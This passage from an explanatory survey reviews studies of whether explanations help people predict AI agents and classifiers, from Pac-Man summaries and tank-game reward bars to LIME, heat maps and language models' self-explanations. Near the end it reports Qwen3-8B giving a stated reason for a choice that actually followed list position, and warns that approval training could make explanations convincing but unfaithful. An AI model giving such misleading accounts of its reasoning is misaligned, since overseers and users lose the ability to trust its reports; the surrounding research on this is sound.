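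Amir and Amir acknowledge two weaknesses in the formula. It depends on the worst available action, which the agent may never take. If the car could also drive into the barrier on the empty motorway, at a value of −100, the importance of that state would rise from 2 to 190 without any change in how the car drives. The formula also relies on the agent's own estimates. If a badly trained car assigned similar values to braking and driving on, the formula would give the state with the pedestrian a low importance, and the summary might leave out the moment its user most needs to see.

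### Can viewers pick the better player?

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for each correct choice. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, while others showed random clips or the first clips from the agent's play.

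The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The first clips particularly misled viewers about the best agent, possibly because it took more risks early in the game and they expected it to die sooner.

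In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved significantly on HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent included a clip of a ghost catching it, and many participants gave this as their reason for choosing the other agent.

People didn't always know when a summary had helped them. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did on one pair, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

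These experiments did not measure fidelity. A viewer can see that one agent eats more ghosts than another and still be unable to predict which way either will turn at the next corner. Amir and Amir list action prediction as a measure for future work.

Summaries can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the most important states and so get similar summaries, even if one is much better overall. It therefore builds summaries from situations where the agents choose different actions. HIGHLIGHTS remains a standard baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025), which develops text summaries, compared against it in a user study. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes summaries made of landmarks, the milestones an agent tries to reach on the way to its goal.

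### Choosing behaviour that reveals the goal

Huang and colleagues wanted people to predict what a driverless car would do in traffic they had never seen it face. They reasoned that a person who knows how the car weighs safety against speed can work out its behaviour in new situations. They represented the car's goal as a reward function:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

Each φ measures one feature of the drive, such as closeness to another car, sharp acceleration or turning. Each weight θ sets how much that feature counts for or against the drive. The car chooses the path, or trajectory, with the highest total reward.

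The viewer has to work backwards from trajectories to weights, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning when a machine does it. Huang and colleagues assumed that viewers start with many possible sets of weights and update their beliefs after each drive:

P(θ | drives) ∝ P(θ) × P(drive 1 | θ) × P(drive 2 | θ) × …

The program then selects drives that make the viewer as confident as possible in the true weights. This is machine teaching in which the viewer learns a reward function, so the choice of drives depends on the learner model, which here is the assumed value of P(drive | θ).

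An exact learner rejects any set of weights that would have produced even a slightly different drive. Suppose the car passes another vehicle 2 metres away, and two other sets of weights would have made it pass at 2.1 metres and 5 metres. An exact learner rules out both sets after one drive, while a person watching on a screen could probably rule out only the one that gives 5 metres.

Huang and colleagues therefore tried five approximate learner models. In some, the learner keeps any set of weights whose best drive is close enough to the one observed, while in others it treats a set of weights as less probable the further its best drive is from the one observed. The models also differ in whether "close" means a similar reward, a similar physical path or the same general strategy, such as merging behind the other car.

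The program selected only one drive for the exact learner, because every wrong set of weights would have produced a different drive. It selected more for the approximate models. The researchers showed the chosen drives to 191 people online and kept the results of the 161 who passed an attention check. Participants then saw six new traffic situations, with four possible trajectories for each, and picked the one they thought best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and gained that many points if they were right or lost that many if they were wrong.

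The best approximate model assumed that people keep any set of weights that would produce a similar-looking path. People taught with it scored significantly higher than those taught with the exact-inference model (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The researchers picked the best model after seeing the scores of all five, so its advantage may be partly luck.

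They next compared the chosen drives with eight drives in random traffic situations, which is closer to what a passenger would see without a teacher. People scored higher after the chosen drives, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). Their errors may explain the difference. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on merges behind another car than people who had seen neither kind of merge.

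Huang and colleagues then had the program include at least one example of each strategy. The best model now did significantly better than random drives (p = 0.049), although they note that this p-value isn't corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Random drives that covered every strategy did not do significantly better than ordinary random ones. The researchers concluded that inferring a goal doesn't fully explain how people extrapolate, and that people may also copy what they have seen the car do.

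### Copying actions or inferring goals

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compares these two kinds of inference. People can copy, by finding the most similar state in the summary and predicting the same action, or they can work out the agent's goal and how it would reach it. Copying works best when the examples resemble as many future states as possible, while inferring a goal depends on seeing choices that rule out other goals.

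The researchers built summaries for each kind of inference and first tested them on programs. With few exceptions, programs predicted the agent much better from summaries built for the kind of inference they used. The researchers then recruited 147 people online for two tasks. In one, an agent treated simulated HIV patients by choosing among four combinations of two drugs, based on six measurements shown as bars. In the other, an agent moved around a grid of coloured squares, and its goal depended only on their colours. Each person saw one summary and predicted nine further actions.

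| Task | Summary built for copying | Summary built for inferring goals | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing drugs | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Moving on a grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the drug task, 78 per cent of participants described copying from similar patients, and only one participant described inferring a goal. The summary built for copying gave them a clear advantage. In the grid task, 27 per cent described inferring a goal and 15 per cent described copying, while the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no significant difference in that task, even among those who inferred a goal.

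The evidence that a mismatch harms people's predictions therefore comes from only one of the two tasks, and the details of that task may have exaggerated the effect. The mismatch cut the copying program's accuracy from 67 to 33 per cent on the nine test questions, but accuracy across all the states outside the summary fell only from 89 to 76 per cent. The summaries also differed in format, with separate patients in the one for copying and short sequences in the one for inferring goals. People may have found the sequences harder to search for a match.

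People's reasoning on the grid seemed to matter more than which summary they saw. Those who described inferring a goal got 66 per cent of the actions right, compared with 27 per cent for those who described copying. But the groups were small (20 and 11 people), and the first group may just have been better at the task. Other participants used features that neither learner model contained. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, despite instructions that only colour mattered.

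### Explaining each decision as it happens

A researcher can also show and explain every decision in a short game, rather than only selected moments. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) did this in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple game in which an agent controls a tank. At each of 14 decisions, the agent attacks one of four objects, which may be enemy or friendly. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when its own side takes damage.

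The 124 participants were mostly students, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which showed which parts of the game most affected the agent's estimates, and a third saw reward bars. The fourth saw both. The reward bars split the agent's estimate for each action into types of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

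Here c is a type of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. Attacking a large fort might be worth +70 for damage to the enemy and −20 for harm to the agent's own side, for a total of 50. Attacking a small fort might be worth +40 and −5, for a total of 35. The totals show that the agent prefers the large fort, but only the bars show that it expects that choice to do more harm to its own side.

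Participants predicted each action and gave a reason before they saw what the agent did and any explanation of it, which prevented leakage.

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points each for saying that it acted consistently, that it tried to maximize its score, and that it attacked enemies rather than friends. They gave 12.5 each for saying that it preferred large targets and that it preferred healthy ones. They also gave smaller bonuses for finer points and smaller deductions for misconceptions. Someone who wrote only that the agent always attacks enemies and prefers large ones would get about 62.5 points, including 25 for describing a consistent rule.

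People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars also helped people notice a flaw in the agent. During training, it had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, so it still expected penalties for this even when attacking enemies. Only eight participants noticed this, and all had seen reward bars. But people with reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than those with only saliency maps.

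The better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Each of the four groups predicted best at several decisions, and none showed evidence of improving as the game went on. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload from the full display, which had 24 reward bars with five saliency maps for each.

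In one of these decisions, a generally correct description led to a wrong prediction. A participant with both explanations reasoned that the agent attacks enemies with more health, which is close to what the scoring rewarded, but the agent attacked a weaker enemy. A participant without explanations correctly predicted that it would choose the enemy with the least health.

People also predicted poorly when the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. On these two decisions, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and everyone who had only reward bars got one of them wrong.

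Participants also expected the agent to defend its friends from enemy tanks. One wrote that "before attacking you need to save your territory first", which sounds like projection. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, possibly because none of its six reward types covered damage to tanks. Participants who saw reward bars predicted these decisions better than the others, although most still got the hard ones wrong.

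Many people with reward bars made their predictions by imagining the next set of bars. Those with only the bars referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group, so the bars may have distracted them from information they needed. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) later combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, which limits the number of moments a viewer has to study.

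### Agents built on language models

A limited search of research preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people predicted the successive actions of a language model agent. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment predicted separate decisions by GPT-4o rather than a series of connected actions.

Recent prediction tests have used other kinds of agents. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people predicted a simulated warehouse robot's plan as the robot described it in stages. They knew where the robot and the objects were, but not which two objects it would collect, which door it would leave by or whether it needed to recharge.

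Researchers have also tested the reverse, whether language models can predict people. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) tests whether models can predict a human collaborator's next move and the thinking behind it. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people played a game with five AI agents, each prompted to express a different personality trait. People cooperated more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one, but the language models predicted nearly the same decisions for both.

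HIGHLIGHTS requires a value for every available action, so it would be hard to apply to a language model agent. An agent that writes its own commands has no short list of actions to compare, and it may not estimate their values. A researcher could still show clips of the agent's work, but would need another way to choose the important moments.

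## Which explanations help people predict a classifier, and how much is too much

In the tank game, the fullest explanations helped people describe the agent better but did not consistently help them predict it better. The cause is hard to find in a game because every move changes both the situation and the explanation. A classifier handles each input separately, so researchers can keep the inputs the same and change only the kind of explanation or the amount of detail.

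### What an explanation adds to an example

Suppose the loan officer sees that the classifier refused a 30-year-old with an income of 35. Every income cut-off above 35 fits this decision, and so does every minimum age above 30. An explanation can rule out some of these rules without another example. If the officer reads that income was the reason, she can discard the age rules. If she also reads that the cut-off is 40, only one rule is left. Few explanations are that complete, and each of the common methods leaves her something different to work out.

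LIME changes the input in many small ways and fits its weighted sum to the classifier's outputs to get a weight for each feature. The officer might see that this applicant's income counted heavily towards refusal and his age hardly mattered. She learns which features to watch, at least for similar applicants, but not where the cut-off is.

The anchors method looks for a short condition, such as "income below 40", that almost guarantees the same output whatever the other features are. The officer can use this condition to predict many refusals, but she learns nothing about applicants who don't meet it.

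A prototype is a known case that the classifier treats as similar to the new one, such as an earlier refused applicant with an income of 30. The prototype method in *Evaluating Explainable AI* is itself a classifier. It turns an input into a list of numbers, z, and scores each class by the closest of that class's prototypes:

score of class c = max exp(−‖z − p‖²), over all prototypes p in class c

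The score is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the distance between z and p grows. The input gets the class with the highest score. The officer would see the closest prototype and the features that contributed most to the match, up to six, but she would have to decide for herself what the two cases have in common.

A path to the decision boundary shows how the output could change. The method generates many altered versions of the input, picks the one that changes the output with the fewest edits, and shows those edits one at a time. For the refused applicant, the path might be a single step from an income of 35 to 41. The income cut-off is then between those two values, but only for applicants like him.

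### Five kinds of explanation on two data sets

*Evaluating Explainable AI* compared these four methods and a composite that combined them. The 32 students had each taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 usable responses. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw explanations. The columns for film reviews and census records each combine both tests, and the columns for the two tests each combine both kinds of data.

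| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights (LIME) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Sufficient rules (Anchors) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Path to the boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two changes were statistically significant: the gain from feature weights on census records (p = 0.014) and the gain from prototypes in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). Even these estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the feature weights that runs from about 2 to 20 points. Two significant results out of twenty comparisons is also not overwhelming evidence, because about one would be expected by chance if no explanation had any effect.

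Feature weights may suit census records because every record has the same fields. A student who learns that education counted towards a prediction of high income for one person can check the next person's education. With film reviews, however, the word with the largest weight in one review may never appear in another.

Prototypes helped only in the test where students could see them while making predictions. In the forward test, students had to rely on memory, which some found hard. The prototype method also complicates the comparison because it comes with its own classifier. These students were therefore predicting a different system from the others, one slightly less accurate on census records (81.9 per cent, compared with 83.5).

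Explanations can be accurate and still not help people predict a classifier, as one film review shows. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After seeing explanations of the original label, students predicted the change in only 7 of 13 responses, and no explanation method improved on their earlier predictions.

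The anchor for the original review was the word "bittersweet", which was enough to make a positive label very likely. But the altered review doesn't contain that word, and a student who knows that a condition is sufficient doesn't know what happens without it. LIME failed to identify what the output depended on. It gave five words weights smaller than 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91 in favour of a positive label. Three of the five were words that changed, but their weights were so small that a student would expect the label to stay the same.

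Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its answer. Feature weights and the composite got the highest average ratings for both kinds of data. Prototypes got the lowest ratings for census records, even though they were the only method with a significant gain in counterfactual tests. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for census records was similar. Ratings and accuracy may be slightly related, but a developer could not use these ratings to choose the most useful explanation.

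Later studies have followed this design to different degrees. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reuses its two rounds of predictions to test explanations that language models write about themselves. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people first classified 20 texts from each of two collections themselves, then predicted a classifier's output while looking at an explanation. The explanation showed how much each concept counted towards each class, so it could reveal the answer. The classifiers also labelled about 80 to 90 per cent of these texts correctly, so people could score well through projection alone.

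### Feedback and heat maps

People can learn a lot about a system without any explanation. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a 2016 system that answered questions about pictures by choosing from 1,000 answers. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 pictures with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some predicted whether the system would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 pictures, some workers saw the true result after each prediction. The researchers then tested everyone on the other 50 without feedback.

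Feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting whether the system would succeed or fail from about 63 to 76 per cent, where always predicting success would have scored 58. It raised their accuracy at predicting the system's exact answer from 21 to 51 per cent. Always choosing the system's most common answer to the question would have scored 31, so workers had learned more than its most common answers. They did also learn habits of that kind, such as that it often answered "no" when asked if it was raining, whatever the picture showed, and that it answered questions about the time with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

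Other workers saw one of three explanations. One was a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The other two were maps of the parts of the picture that influenced the answer, one of them made with a method called Grad-CAM. None made a significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, without it or only during training. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

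The bar charts may have contained too little information. A program that used the top five confidence values to predict failures was right 61 per cent of the time, while one that used all 1,000 was right 81 per cent of the time. The Grad-CAM maps were more informative, since a program that combined them with the question was right 73 per cent of the time. But workers who received feedback were already about that accurate without a map.

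Heat maps helped in two of the three tasks that Colin, Fel and colleagues gave to 1,150 people online in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Three times, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most also saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so the maps couldn't give away the answers. Each person saw only one kind of map or none, so repeated questions couldn't affect the results. Some people saw maps made from the picture alone, without using the classifier, to check whether any map would make participants pay more attention.

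In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by looking at the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier identified leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the dogs and foxes, the researchers balanced the pictures so that the classifier was right about half of them. The table gives people's average accuracy over the three tests for some of the maps:

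| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM was the best of the six methods for huskies and wolves but not significantly better than no map for leaves. Simple saliency maps showed the opposite pattern. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several slightly altered copies of a picture, helped significantly in both tasks. None of the six methods helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because people who saw maps made without the classifier did slightly better than the baseline on leaves.

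The researchers then considered whether the maps failed for foxes because they were less faithful, meaning that the highlighted areas had less influence on the classifier's answer. A common test of faithfulness is to erase the highlighted areas and measure how much the classifier's confidence falls. Maps that scored well on this test were no more useful to people, and some of the highest-scoring maps were the least useful for dogs and leaves. Simpler maps were more useful for dogs, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

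The results did vary with how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. A map shows which part of a picture affects the classifier's output, but not which feature of that part matters. If the map highlights snow, people can work out the classifier's rule, because they can see which new pictures contain snow. Both kinds of fox have ears, so if the map highlights an ear, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to its size, shape or colour. This account is plausible, but with only three pairs of classes, the researchers couldn't rule out other differences between the tasks.

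The six methods also differ in many ways besides faithfulness, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) instead examines how the correctness of explanations affects people's predictions of 20 decisions. People can't use domain knowledge or visual intuition in its task, which removes the projection that complicates studies with familiar animals. The study treats above-chance prediction in this setting as a minimum requirement for an explanation, though meeting it may not help people work better with the system.

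### Two features or eight, shown or hidden

An explanation can contain too little information, like the heat map of a fox, or too much. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) varied the amount of information in four experiments with 3,800 people. Their system estimated the price of New York apartments, so its output was a number instead of a class. It multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and added the results.

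In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people were given a formula that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others were given one that used all eight facts. Only some people in each group saw the coefficients. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded price, so any differences in people's predictions had to come from how the formula was presented.

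After ten practice apartments, participants predicted the formula's price for each of twelve new ones. The researchers measured how far off they were:

simulation error = |formula's price − person's prediction of it|

People who saw the two coefficients had the smallest errors, and people who saw all eight had the largest, larger even than those of people who saw no coefficients. The best and worst groups' errors differed by $129,000, on apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. The researchers hadn't planned to test whether the group with eight coefficients did worst, but they found the same result in their second experiment. A likely reason is that few people will multiply and add eight numbers in their heads, while those who couldn't see the coefficients could still rely on the prices they had seen during practice.

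Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting a large mistake by the formula. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and priced the apartment at $1.5 million, which was much too high. Participants saw this price and then estimated the apartment's value themselves. Those who had seen coefficients gave estimates closer to the formula's price than those who hadn't (p = 0.003). Participants who saw the two coefficients gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

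People who couldn't see the coefficients apparently assumed, wrongly, that the formula would account for the strange layout, so they predicted a lower price than it gave. That prediction was still on the screen when they estimated the apartment's value, and it may have helped them by pulling their estimate down.

A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices more typical of the United States, gave the same results. But in a third, with 1,000 people, seeing the coefficients did no detectable harm. Those participants had estimated the value of every apartment before they saw the formula, so they had already looked closely at the one with three bathrooms.

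The fourth experiment tested whether attention was the cause. Its 800 participants used only the two-feature formula and didn't have to predict its price. Again, those who saw the coefficients corrected the mistake less. But when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference disappeared.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute these results to information overload, meaning that the extra numbers on the screen made people less likely to notice the strange layout. But two coefficients are not much extra information, and people may instead have stopped examining the apartment once they could follow the calculation. The warning's success is consistent with both explanations, because it told people to take the unusual layout into account. The researchers didn't record what people looked at or how they reasoned, so the experiments can't show which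 explanation is right.

### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

Length is only part of the problem, because there are different ways to shorten an explanation. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes soundness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). Suppose a classifier refuses anyone with an income below 40 or debts above 50. The explanation "it refuses people with incomes below 40" is sound but incomplete. "It approves people who earn more than they owe" covers both features but isn't sound, because the classifier would refuse someone with an income of 60 and debts of 55.

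The researchers gave 17 people up to eight songs that a music recommender had chosen. The system found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs using 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations described the 100 trees by showing a sample of them. Less sound ones described a single tree that imitated the 100, or a rule based on one feature, such as loudness. The more complete explanations included more of the similar listeners, the system's confidence and a diagram of the whole process. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it.

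Three of the four best mental models came from people given the soundest and most complete explanations, although the researchers had expected those explanations to overwhelm them. People with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst mental models. They concentrated on the complicated decision trees and had little else to help them understand the system. People with complete but oversimplified explanations did second best on average, but three of them trusted their explanations less than anyone else in the study did. One could not understand why the system kept relying on loudness and nothing else.

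Each group had only four or five people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The scores also counted participants' correct and incorrect statements about the system, and people who describe a system well may not predict it well. This may be why complete explanations did well here while the complete list of eight coefficients did badly. Participants can describe the role of a decision tree after reading about it, but they have to do arithmetic to predict a price from eight coefficients. The music study also gave people much more time, in sessions of up to two hours, and a researcher repeatedly asked them to explain what they had seen.

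*Tell Me More?* by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), an earlier experiment with 62 people, gives stronger evidence that people can absorb a detailed explanation when they have time for it. Half of them had a 15-minute lesson in how to use an internet radio service. The others had the same lesson and another 15 minutes on how the service chose music. The researchers then asked which action would produce a desired change, such as more music by artists similar to the Beatles. People with the longer lesson scored higher, and still did after five days of using the service. Neither group's average score changed significantly over those days, so ordinary use did not make up for the missing lesson. But a human teacher gave the lessons, and an automatic explanation might not work as well.

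People can add their own assumptions to an explanation even when it is complete. Every participant in the 2013 study had a full list of the recommender's inputs, yet each thought at some point that it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, address this problem by pairing explanations so that one makes up for likely misreadings of the other. The pairs have to be chosen with those misreadings in mind, since simply combining four methods did not clearly help the students in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

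### What length and new terms cost

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much harder different kinds of complexity make an explanation to use. They asked people to recommend meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers wrote a list of rules as the explanation, such as one that gives spices to a calm alien. Participants used the rules to work out the system's recommendation, to check a recommendation, or to say whether changing one fact would change the outcome.

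The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who passed a set of practice questions. They varied the length of the explanation, the number of new concepts it introduced, and how often the same conditions appeared in different rules. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to work out before applying a rule. In the lender's case, an explanation might define "stretched" as having an income below 40 and debts above 20, then include the rule that the classifier refuses stretched applicants.

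New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so an explanation with five new concepts took about 24 seconds longer than one with a single new concept. Each extra line of rules added only about 1 second, so ten lines took about 9 seconds longer than two. Length had a clearly significant effect in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which. Repeating conditions made little difference.

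People were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when the rules defined a term for it and then used that term. The researchers suggest that the separate definitions made the explanation harder to scan. Highlighting the relevant words might therefore reduce the difference, but they did not test this.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but that doesn't show that complexity is harmless. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, excluded those who struggled with the practice questions, and let participants see the rules while they answered. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people can apply an explanation in front of them, but not how much of it they would remember. People took longer and made more mistakes when asked about a changed fact than when asked for the recommendation.

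### How much to show

The best way to shorten an explanation is to use a simpler system, if one works as well. The two price formulas were almost equally accurate, each accounting for 82 per cent of the variation in apartment prices. People who saw the two-feature formula therefore had an explanation that was short, sound and complete. Designers have to choose between these qualities only when a simple system would perform worse, as is common with images and text.

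When an explanation has to be shortened, the evidence supports cutting new terms before rules. If the times from the alien experiment applied to a loan officer who reviews 100 applications a day, ten lines of rules instead of two would take her about 15 extra minutes a day, and four more new concepts would take about 40. The extra lines are probably worth the time if they describe a reason for refusal that she would otherwise miss. Replacing the real rule with a simpler one that is sometimes false has less support. This reduced trust in the music study, and a user who learns the false rule will make wrong predictions wherever it differs from the real one.

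These drawbacks apply when the officer can keep the explanation in view. A shorter explanation may be better if she has to learn it and then work without it, because the students who had to put their examples away found it hard to remember what they had learned. Feedback is another option, since the workers who saw the results of 50 predictions learned to predict a system that no explanation had helped people predict. The officer also needs to look at the applicant, whatever she is shown about the rule. Warning people about unusual cases helped them catch the price formula's mistakes, while showing them its coefficients made them worse at it.

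The right amount of detail may also depend on how people receive it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, an author's account of a recent experiment, describes varying both the depth of an explanation and whether it arrived all at once or in stages. The most important finding was that the effect of adding detail depended on which way the explanation arrived. The experiment concerned explanations of training data and did not test prediction, but Kulesza and colleagues had made a similar suggestion about their recommender. Their participants mostly consulted the explanations of particular songs and artists and rarely looked at the diagram of the whole process. Yet half of those who used the diagram described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. The researchers therefore suggested starting with the reasons for a particular recommendation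 and letting people open the general account when they want it.

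## Whether a language model's own explanations make it more predictable

Language models can already give explanations in stages, as Kulesza and colleagues suggested. Users can easily ask a model why it gave an answer, then ask about anything unclear. Mayne and colleagues list three advantages of these self-explanations over other methods: they are easy to read, can express complicated reasons, and let users ask follow-up questions.

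However, the reason a model gives may not be what determined its answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In all 30 attempts it picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first on the list. Its written reasoning was that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A user who believed the stated reason would have expected the model to pick the show just as often from last place.

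Researchers usually study two kinds of self-explanation: a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and a post-hoc explanation, in which it justifies an answer it has already given. Chains of thought have not consistently done better than post-hoc explanations in prediction tests, though they might seem more trustworthy because the answer follows from the reasoning.

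### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

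The main task used yes-or-no questions that require several facts. After a model had answered and explained, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten new questions that the explanation seemed to cover. People who had passed a qualifying test then read the explanation and decided which answer it implied for each new question, if any. About 59 per cent of the questions had an implied answer. The researchers put those questions to the model and calculated two scores:

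precision = questions where the model gives the implied answer / questions with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions with an implied answer

If an explanation implies answers to six new questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Generality measures how varied the six questions are. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words across both, ignoring common ones such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six words, so their similarity is 0.5. An explanation that covered only questions like these would have low generality.

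Precision on the factual questions averaged about 80 per cent. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, but chains of thought and post-hoc explanations showed no clear difference. To check the measure, the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

The 80 per cent score is hard to judge because nobody made predictions without the explanations. The models had answered 76 per cent of the original questions correctly. If the new questions were about as difficult, a reader who ignored the explanations and predicted the correct answer every time might have scored nearly as well.

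People also rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. For each question, the researchers compared four explanations, one of each kind from each model, to see whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The correlation between plausibility and precision averaged 0.012, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so disagreement between raters does not explain the result. Developers often train language models on human approval, and this finding suggests that such training could make explanations more convincing without making the models easier to predict.

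The researchers also found no relationship between generality and precision. Explanations that covered a wide range of questions were no more or less likely to be right about them than narrower explanations.

### Eighteen models, with a baseline

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline, which is how well a predictor does without the explanation. They studied 18 models from five families, all released in 2025. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign, and explained its answer. A predictor saw the model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The study used 7,000 such pairs of cases from seven data sets.

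The predictors were five language models, and no people took part. The table shows their average fidelity for some of the models they had to predict:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

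Explanations improved predictions about all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved, ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. It rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

Random variation in the models' answers explained only part of the remaining errors. In principle, an explanation could help by including a warning that the model might answer differently next time, but Mayne and colleagues never saw such a warning.

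An explanation can also help readers predict a model's answers without revealing anything specific to that model. If a model says that chest pain during exercise points to heart disease, a reader could use that to predict the answers of any competent model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations improved predictions more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some access to information about themselves that outsiders lack.

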